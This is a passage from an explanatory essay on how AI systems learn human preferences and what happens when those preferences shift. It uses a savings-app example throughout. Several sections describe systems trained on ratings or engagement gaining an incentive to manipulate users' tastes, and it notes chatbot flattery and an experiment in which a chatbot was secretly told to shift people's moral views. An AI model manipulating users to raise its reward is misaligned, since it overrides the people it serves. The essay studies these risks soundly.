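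When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Such a pair is enough to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. In one, Anna wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. In a third, she always does the opposite of what she wants.

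Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair of preferences and decision rule from its opposite, in which all of Anna's preferences are reversed and she aims for what she likes least. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and they add very little to the length of the program.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible description is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are biased and by how much. In Ariely's experiment, for example, it would have to separate how much of a student's offer for a keyboard came from wanting the keyboard and how much came from a social security number. People disagree about which behaviour is rational, even within the same culture. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which choices are rational.

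Some of these steps are better supported than others. The proof that every reward function fits is one line long. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complicated than absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments.

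That conjecture is the easiest part to dispute. A sensible description of Anna may be complicated, but her behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces all of it might work by representing what she wants and where she goes wrong. In that case, a search for short programs could find her real preferences. Nobody has shown whether the shortest program works this way.

The mirror image is harder to rule out. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit in the program that describes a theory halves the theory's probability. If the mirror image needs two more bits than the sensible version, it is a quarter as probable, which leaves a 20% chance that Anna wants the opposite of what she seems to want. Observing her behaviour can't lower that figure, because both versions predict the same behaviour.

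This problem differs from the one Rawat and Rust describe, where watching a person in two environments can help. To solve this one, the observer needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that people usually choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and reason that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what other people want. The softmax rule already includes the assumption that people are more likely to choose the options they value more.

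How much we need to assume is an open question. In a follow-up, *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, which is enough for an algorithm to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. Without the labels, the algorithm would treat that writing as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too alike for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, the bias in Ariely's experiment, is formally very close to a taste.

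Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on the post that a learner could compare what people do with what they approve of. If Anna takes the £65 but says she would rather be someone who waits, her choice may reflect a bias. This works only if the bias affects her actions and her approval differently. If the impatient partner has also changed her opinion of waiting, the comparison won't reveal the bias.

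Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning a bias can work better than assuming the wrong one. But to make the planner learnable, the researchers had to replace an exact planning method with an approximate one, and they lost far more accuracy this way than they gained by learning the biases. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

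### Letting the estimate move

The simplest way to allow for change is to give old choices less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) do this for chatbots in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They multiply the weight of each comparison by a factor γ for every time step since someone made it. With a γ of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

Suppose the app has ten of Anna's choices from before the shift and ten from after, one per step, and takes a weighted average on the log scale. With a γ of 0.95, it estimates K at 0.017, so it values the delayed £100 at £66 and still wrongly predicts that she will refuse £65. With a γ of 0.9, it estimates K at 0.019, so it values the delayed £100 at £64 and correctly predicts that she will accept £65. But if the influence wears off within a week, the lower γ will make the next prediction worse.

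Son and colleagues tested their method on data with simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Their method predicted the latest preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that assume fixed preferences. Giving a standard method the date of each comparison didn't help much. When preferences changed suddenly and recently, their method led by as much as 20 points, because nearly all the data was out of date. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as the standard method.

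One method that allows for changing preferences needs a date for every comparison, enough data from each period and a known limit on how much preferences can change in total. It may also need much more data. In theory, its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas methods for fixed preferences can achieve the square root, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times.

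A learner that keeps interacting with people may also stop gathering the evidence it needs. If the app treats Anna's preference for waiting as certain, it may offer her only long-term accounts and never detect that she has changed. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method that responds to surprising feedback by trying more options. In the tenth round of a simulation where 75% of users changed quickly over three rounds and then settled down, it was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always picked the apparent best option. The researchers didn't test preferences that keep changing, which they consider unrealistic.

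*PREFER* (2026) found something similar with software that summarises product reviews. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, both versions adjusted late because they got feedback only after each summary. The version that chose its material partly at random recovered better.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested how AI agents perform when the preferences they remember are out of date. The agents fetched and placed objects for 40 simulated users and shopped for another 20. Some agents could ask a question before acting, some received corrections after a mistake, and some had both kinds of feedback. After one round of learning and testing, the researchers changed the users' preferences and ran a second round. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent got right.

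| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, asks first | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, gets corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could ask questions only before acting ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. It stopped asking because it treated its outdated notes as reliable. But in the shopping tasks, the same kind of agent did twice as well as the agent without memory, so outdated memories don't always do more harm than good.

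Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that receives no corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely after preferences change, while an agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one per change. The proof assumes that the user's instructions are otherwise unambiguous, and that the user notices every mistake and corrects it accurately. Real users may not do this, since people in Wu's experiment seldom objected when the page swapped their choices.

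The app could also replace its single estimate of Anna's K with a range of possible values that widens over time. Suppose that, after she answers its questions before the shift, its estimate of her ln K has a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that she prefers the delayed £100 to £65 today would then be 97%. If the app models her taste as drifting at random, with a variance of 0.05 added each week, that probability would fall to 76% after twelve weeks, which would be a good reason to ask her again before acting. The rate of drift is hard to choose, because the app can learn it only by measuring people more than once.

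### Records, experiments and repeated questions

If the app had recorded when Anna met her partner, it could have divided her data at that point. A record of what people saw before they chose is therefore useful, but much of what influences people happens where no app can record it, and a complete record would be a serious intrusion. Records can also mislead, because people partly choose what they see, just as they choose their friends.

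Randomised exposure deals with that problem. Moutoussis and colleagues assigned each participant a more patient or less patient partner partly at random. Comparing people who started out alike but met different partners shows the average effect of a partner, but not what Anna's K would have been with a different partner. Randomised exposure also requires deliberately influencing people, who may not have agreed to it.

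A learner can check whether a preference has changed by asking the same question again, but one repeat isn't enough, because noise and real change both make people contradict themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same chatbot answer three days later in 68% of cases. If the figure had been about the same after an hour, noise would be the likely explanation. If it had been much higher after an hour, their preferences might have changed over the three days, although they might also have remembered their first answers.

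Repeated questions also help show how accurate a model could be. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences from people it had not trained on. People repeated their own clear preferences 74% of the time, as we would expect if their preferences were fixed and they chose the answer they really preferred about 85% of the time. On those assumptions, even a perfect model would be wrong about 15% of the time, so more than half of this model's errors would be unavoidable. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 46 repeated judgments.

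### Which uses suffer most?

Assuming fixed preferences does little harm when the aim is to predict what a large group will choose next week. Tastes have little time to change, and changes in different directions mostly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people each shift as much as Anna did, but a random half become more patient and the other half less. The group's typical K would usually change by less than 6%, although Anna's more than doubled. But if the same influence reached everyone, the shifts would add up.

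Some evidence suggests that group preferences are easy to measure. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements had labels and 0.966 when they didn't. This doesn't show that the preferences would be the same a year later, but a company planning next week's advertisements doesn't need them to be. The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe also learned from a huge number of trips, so a few drivers changing their minds would hardly have affected it.

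Assuming that preferences are fixed is much more dangerous when a system estimates one person's values and then acts on them for years. Other people's data can't cancel out a shift, and the same error in K matters more over longer delays. Anna's shift reduced the value of £100 in 30 days by about 23%. If the same formula holds over a year, the shift would halve the value of £100 in a year's time, from about £22 to £11. If an app chose her pension plan based on her choices during one unusual afternoon, she might not correct it until she retired.

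## What happens when the system that learns preferences also influences them?

So far Anna's savings app has only recorded her choices. A real app also decides which accounts and offers she sees, and these may change how much she minds waiting. If they do, the app is learning from choices it helped produce. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices needn't be evidence of an independent preference.

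The problem gets worse if developers train the app to make Anna's ratings as high as possible, because the app can raise them by changing what she likes as well as by finding things she already likes. Suppose the app has few good long-term accounts but many offers of instant cash. Each week it shows her one or the other, and she rates it out of 10. While she is patient, she gives the long-term accounts a 6 and the instant cash a 2. But one week of instant cash makes her permanently impatient, and from then on she gives instant cash a 9.

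Over ten weeks, the long-term accounts earn 60 points. Instant cash earns 2 points in the first week and 9 in each of the other nine, for a total of 83, but it is worth only 20 points when judged by Anna's original tastes. Training that keeps the highest-rated policy will still select instant cash, even if nobody meant to make her impatient.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The ordinary version, which inverse reinforcement learning also uses, has situations, actions and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, θ. When the system takes action a in situation s, both the situation and the state of mind may change:

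probability of the next situation and state of mind = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward for that step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good under one state of mind θ and bad under another. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model doesn't distinguish a change of taste from a change of belief.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total score from the third step onward. The original Bob would want the system never to show them and the converted Bob would want it always to show them, so someone has to decide which Bob's judgment counts.

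Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward influence |
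| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that version |
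| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The ratings in Anna's example are a real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that maximising this kind of reward favours influence in a simple class of cases, where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, the best policy over a long enough period always causes the change. For Anna, the average is 9 after the change and at best 6 without it.

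Planning only one step ahead removes some of a system's incentives to influence people but creates others. It would protect Anna, since instant cash scores worse in the first week. But it wouldn't protect people from clickbait, which gets a good response now and makes them trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account.

Judging the system by the person's initial preferences seems safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the standard. However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. This objective can even reward changing someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and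 keep him there.

ParetoUD avoids all of this by permitting only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the only such policy is doing nothing. ParetoUD would probably also rule out most teaching and therapy if some earlier version of the person would have objected.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training recommenders on clicks over a long period resembles real-time reward. Chatbot training resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. That would help explain why chatbots flatter people. But the examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

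The numbers also don't show whether an influence is bad. If the system offered Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, the scores could be the same even though the influence was good.

### Recommender systems

This concern is older than chatbots. By 2022, YouTube, Meta and other companies had worked on training recommenders to increase long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how such training might change users' preferences by simulating users who gradually adopted whatever preferences were more convenient given the content they expected to see. Some preferences also made these simulated users more predictable, and therefore easier to engage.

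The researchers scored each recommender by the simulated users' current preferences, by their initial ones, and by the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

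The long-term recommender performed best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. It pushed users' preferences toward a single point, and the short-term recommender did so to a lesser degree. The penalty prevented most of this but moderately reduced engagement.

These results don't show that real recommenders change people's tastes, because they come from a simulation that the researchers deliberately designed to reward manipulation. There is experimental evidence that platforms influence people in other ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed, and a study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised. But moods and political opinions can change while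 how much people mind delay or risk stays the same.

### Do AI systems change what people choose?

In Garvert and colleagues' experiment, people's discount rates shifted toward those of a computer partner, but that partner was a simple program with fixed preferences. Recent experiments with AI models mostly study advice and conversation, and the one that comes closest to testing risk preferences is about pensions.

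*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, chosen at random, and could revise their own. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Of the 81% who revised their portfolios, nearly all moved toward the recommendation, typically about halfway.

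Because participants were randomly assigned, practice or a general drift can't explain the difference between the groups. But the difference may not reflect a change of taste, since participants had reason to think that the AI knew which products would do well, and they never chose again without its advice. The 37% is close to the 36% weight that the Bayesian model gives Anna's partner, but people also move partway toward advice about matters of fact. A better test would measure people's choices between gambles with known odds before and after they learned to predict an AI model's choices, as Pan and colleagues did with simulated partners.

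In Choi and colleagues' study, adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. Poor explanations may matter more. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system that justified it poorly.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no clear effect of advice on a choice about real money. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. None of these differences was significant, but the data are compatible with the AI reducing donations by as much as £10, about a third of what people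 gave without advice.

The AI may have had little effect because it didn't push participants in any particular direction. When the researchers asked the model itself how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. So the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if developers trained a model to increase or reduce donations.

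Conversations with an AI can also influence people when it has instructions not to recommend anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In the second of three rounds, some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-generated list of considerations. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values after each round. Compared with those who read the list, those who talked to an AI gave 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight to personal interests relative to social ones.

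This is closer to a change of taste, because the questionnaire measured how much weight people gave to different goals. But the difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, when nobody used AI. The conversation may only have brought career and achievement to mind for a few minutes.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that lasted at least two weeks. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and were 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise went from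 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had any of these.

The design has a serious problem, because noise alone would also lower high ratings and raise low ones. The comparison scenarios, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, had average ratings close to the middle of the scale, where noise would shift the average little. Noise might also have more effect after two weeks than after a few minutes, when people can still remember their first answers. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

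Even if the shifts are real, the arguments may have changed what people believe about an act, such as how much harm it does, without changing how much they care about harm. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was small and inconsistent.

AI systems may also affect people's preference for using AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for similar conversations in the future. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so their answers may not reflect a lasting change. Participants may have come to enjoy talking to AI more, or may only have learned that it was better than they expected. A company that measures success by use would count either change as an improvement.

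People's opinions of an AI system seem to predict its influence poorly. Maier and colleagues' participants found the AI much more convincing than human advisers, but it didn't clearly change their donations. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's perceptions of the AI didn't predict whose values would shift.

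### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers can also influence annotators on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's judgments fit the model of choice that a learner assumes. The usual remedy for a mismatch is to improve the model.

Participants compared short paths in a video game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The most common model assumes people prefer the path with the higher total so far, called the partial return. Another assumes they prefer the path with less regret, the number of points lost through poor decisions.

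Suppose the destination is ten moves away, so the best possible score is 40. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path B goes three moves toward the destination and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. Path A has the higher partial return, but it also has the higher regret. After path A, the vehicle can finish with a score of at most 36, so the path's regret is 4. After path B, it can still finish with 40, so the regret is zero.

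The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward one rule or the other. Showing participants each path's partial return or regret worked for both rules, as did teaching them to calculate it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly toward partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly toward regret. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

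After training, participants also judged paths in a different game. Those who had learned partial return still applied it, but training in regret made no significant difference, perhaps because the calculations had tired people. In a version of the first game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people toward another.

The case for this approach is that every interface influences answers, so developers may as well choose one whose effects they understand. A clear question can change someone's answer without changing what they want. Different questions can also provide different information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. A system could learn from both judgments if each were labeled as being about the outcome or the decision.

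The researchers say that their methods leave people's underlying goals alone, but the experiment can't really test this because they gave participants the goal by explaining how the game awards points. A person comparing two chatbot answers has no such scoring rule and may be working out what they value as they go. If they are trained to count only immediate outcomes, they may ignore something they care about, and the system won't be able to learn it from their choices.

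Data can also fit a model better without being better data. If annotators learned always to choose the answer on the left, a model that assumed this would predict their choices perfectly and learn nothing about what they wanted. The data should be judged by whether the learner recovers the right goals from them, which it did more often after the intervention in most of the experiments. But when people learned to use partial return, the learned reward function performed comparatively poorly even though their judgments fitted the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

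If predicting a partner's choices can change people's own discount rates, weeks of applying a developer's rule might also have a lasting effect on annotators' own preferences. Developers could check this by measuring those preferences before and after training, and comparing any change with that in people who did the same amount of work without the training.

### Influence compared with what?

The most direct safeguard is to penalize the system for influencing users' preferences. The 2022 recommender study did this by adding two terms to the system's score. The first was how much users would have liked the content under their initial preferences, and the second was how much they would have liked it under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

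Adding only the first of these would protect Anna. Her current ratings favour instant cash by 83 points to 60, but her initial tastes favour the long-term accounts by 60 to 20. If the two count equally, the long-term accounts lead by 120 to 103. To protect her, the initial tastes need a weight of at least 0.58 over ten weeks, and 0.75 over a very long period. A penalty below these weights would leave the best policy unchanged.

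Any such penalty needs a baseline, and different baselines can give opposite results. Suppose Anna's K was 0.010 when she installed the app and is now 0.015, so she has become less patient. Suppose also that she would have met the impatient partner anyway, and that without the app her K would now be 0.023. The app has then made her more patient than she would otherwise have been. A penalty for moving away from her initial tastes would favour this influence, because it kept her closer to them, but a penalty for any departure from what would have happened without the app would discourage it.

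However, using initial preferences as the baseline treats the ordinary changes of growing up as a problem. The 2022 study therefore included random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. But random recommendations influence people too, and someone shown a random selection of a site's videos may develop tastes they would never have developed offline. The equivalent for a chatbot is even less clear, because refusing to answer, giving a bland answer and sending the person to a search engine could all affect them differently.

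Kanwal and Tran propose giving each system a limited budget for influence, measured against a baseline that suits its purpose. People often want a teacher to change them, so the baseline for a teaching program might be a human tutor. Choosing a baseline also means deciding how much influence is acceptable. If the baseline for Anna's app were a salesperson who earned commission on instant cash offers, the app could influence her a great deal and stay within its budget.

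They also propose checking whether people endorse the result under the preferences they end up with. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, because the impatient Anna is happy with her instant cash. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. That last limit might help if Anna still wanted to save for a house, but not if the app had changed that goal too.

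Even with an agreed baseline, developers have to estimate what would have happened without the system. The 2022 study trained a model to predict this from simulated users' past choices. The model underestimated the harm from the recommender without a penalty, giving that recommender a combined score of 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised one higher. With real people, developers have no true figure to check against. A company could instead randomly assign some users to a version without personalised recommendations, much as Maier and colleagues gave some participants no adviser. That would measure the average influence across users, but not the influence on a particular user such as Anna.

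The result would also depend on when the company measured it. Rahman and colleagues found a shift when they tested straight after the conversation, but almost none one task later. Waiting longer would separate lasting changes from passing ones. But if Anna opens the app every day, it could renew a brief influence each time she makes a choice, and a test after a month without the app would miss that influence.

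## If preferences can be shifted, which should a learner try to satisfy?

Suppose Anna is travelling and out of reach, and has left her savings app to accept or refuse small offers for her. It receives an offer of £65 today or £100 in 30 days. With her earlier K of 0.010, she would have waited for the £100, but her K has been 0.023 since she met the impatient partner, so she would now take the £65. The app has measured both values well, but it still has to decide which one to act on, and more data about her choices won't settle that.

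### A fixed taste behind changing choices

Perhaps Anna's taste never changed. Stigler and Becker (1977) propose in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should look for changes in prices and incomes whenever behaviour changes.

Their argument depends on separating what people buy from what they ultimately want. On their account, someone who listens to more classical music every year wanted the enjoyment of music all along. Practice has made each hour of listening more enjoyable, so the person listens more, which looks like acquiring a taste. They explain advertising the same way. Suppose a buyer wants prestige, and a £200 necklace seems to offer ten units of it, at £20 a unit. If an advertisement convinces the buyer that the necklace offers twenty units, the price falls to £10 a unit. The buyer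 wants prestige as much as before but now believes the necklace provides more of it.

Something similar may have happened to Anna. If her partner convinced her that ready money is more useful than she had thought, the app should act on the later figure if that belief is true and on the earlier one if it is false. But Stigler and Becker would probably distrust both figures, because they doubt that impatience is a taste at all. They note that consistently assuming stable preferences implies a discount rate of zero, so Anna would never value money less merely because it comes later. Her K would then measure something else, such as a need for cash or a doubt about getting paid.

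But an analyst can explain any change in behaviour by a hidden price that nobody has measured. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. They argue that a change of taste is too easy an explanation, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes have to fit the usual laws of demand. This is a good argument about how to do economics, but a weaker guide to helping someone. In their model, heroin users who accurately foresee the consequences are better off than they would be if somebody stopped them. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt that the model measures what is good for a person.

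The economist Charles Plott offered a version that is more useful to the app. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes his "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that everyone has coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task until they have had enough practice and have enough at stake. Anna has rarely had to put a price on a month's delay, so 0.010 and 0.023 may both be early guesses. The app should give her real experience of waiting and of not waiting, then try to satisfy the preference she settles on.

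The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if rational choice needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, but the same cue often helps them judge correctly. Likewise, whatever made Anna follow her partner may also have produced the taste she had before.

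Sugden and other economists tested Plott's hypothesis and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated practice with real incentives. No experiment could count against the hypothesis unless its defenders say how much practice is enough, because they could always reply that people needed more.

### Tastes made for the occasion

Preference reversals suggest that there may be no ranking for an observer to recover. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asks in what sense preferences exist if people construct them while answering.

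Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use this idea against economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They cite an experiment in which the typical value students put on a coffee mug was $3.12 when they could choose between the mug and money, but $7.12 when they were given the mug and could sell it back. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

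Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. To find out what Joe really prefers, some economists would ask what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may have no reason to weigh pleasure against health in one particular way. If so, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is more prominent. They argue that economists who expect him to have a settled ranking are imagining a rational agent trapped inside a "psychological shell", and that psychology gives no grounds for believing such an agent exists.

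A SuperAnna could be in the same position. She would know exactly what she could do with £65 today or £100 next month, and still have no reason to discount the delay at one rate instead of the other. In that case she has no real K for either figure to match. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional deciding for a client may fit a model with consistent preferences to the client's choices, as long as nobody claims that these are the client's underlying preferences. They also favour standards that respect people's choices without referring to underlying preferences. The app might then try to keep the offer open until Anna can answer for herself.

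Kahneman disagreed, in emails to Sugden, who later published them. He accepted that choices depend on context, but thought people also have opinions about which contexts bring out their "true self". Most would say they are more themselves when they are calm and have time to reflect. In an informal study, he asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes when asked about the lost cash. Those asked in the other order said yes both times. Kahneman took this as a sign that people trusted their answer about the cash more.

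If Kahneman is right, the app should use whichever taste Anna would recognise as her own. Sugden replied that people's opinions about their true selves may depend on context too. Researchers could test this by showing people the choices they made before and after meeting the partner, and asking which are more like them. They would ask some people that afternoon and others a month later. If each group preferred whichever choices matched its current mood, the true self would be no more stable than K.

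*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which is usually taken to mean that a person's attitudes fit together, however the person arrived at them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it may not help the app much, since choices with a K of 0.010 fit together as well as choices with a K of 0.023.

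### Does the Bayesian model show that there is a true taste?

The model of Moutoussis and colleagues assumes a true taste, since Anna can be unsure of her discount rate only if there is a rate for her to be right or wrong about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that when designers build AI systems for users who are still learning what they like, they assume each user has a true set of preferences that the user doesn't yet know.

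A good fit to the data can't confirm this assumption. The model predicts that Anna will move 36% of the way to her partner, but she would move just as far if she had no true taste and absorbed 36% of the difference from anyone whose choices she learned. She might also become more consistent in that case, because people can grow surer of a taste they have just made up.

The two possibilities predict different things once people gain experience. Suppose half of a large group of people like Anna get a partner ten times less patient, and the other half get a partner ten times more patient. The model predicts a typical K of 0.023 in the first half and 0.0044 in the second. Everyone then spends several months receiving small payments, some immediate and some delayed, so that they find out how much they mind waiting. If there is a true taste and experience reveals it, the gap between the halves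 should shrink. It should go from about 5.3-fold to about 1.4-fold if the experience is as informative as an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. If people instead construct their tastes as they go, experience has no true taste to reveal, and the gap could persist.

The experiment also needs people who meet the partners but don't get the payments, because the influence might fade anyway. Simon (2008) describes preferences that shifted while people were making a decision, then returned to their starting point after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon suggests that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, which leaves them free to choose differently next time. Someone who believes in stable tastes could say instead that people had returned to their real preferences.

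The evidence for a true taste would be stronger if people with experience converged more than people without it, and if they reached the same K whether they chose between payments or named a price for them. A bank could guarantee the payments, so that people didn't become more patient just by learning to trust the experimenter. If people didn't converge, the result would be harder to interpret, since a few months may be too short.

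### What an informed Anna would want

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton judged what is good for people by what they would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Brandt asked whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

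This standard gives the app an answer if Anna's partner was like those in the experiments. Researchers typically derived such a partner's discount rate from the participant's own, so that rate is not evidence of how much people like Anna mind waiting. Her shift may have been sensible given what she believed about the partner, but an informed Anna would know the partner was a program and would presumably want the app to go back to 0.010. If the partner was a real neighbour with a life much like hers, she might want to keep some of the shift.

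The app could test this by explaining the experiment to her and asking again. But in the study by Garvert and colleagues, people's preferences shifted even when they knew their partner was a computer, so the explanation might not change her answer. If her K stayed at 0.023, it would be hard to tell whether she had not taken in the explanation or now disliked waiting more.

Full information might also change the person it is supposed to help. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised versions of this problem in the 1990s. To know what a life of saving and a life of spending are like, Anna would have to experience both, and the first might affect how she experienced the second. A fully informed Anna might be so different from the actual Anna, who gets the money, that her wishes would have little authority over her. Railton's version partly answers this, because the informed Anna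 only gives advice and considers what suits the actual Anna. It is still unclear whether every informed version of Anna would give the same advice.

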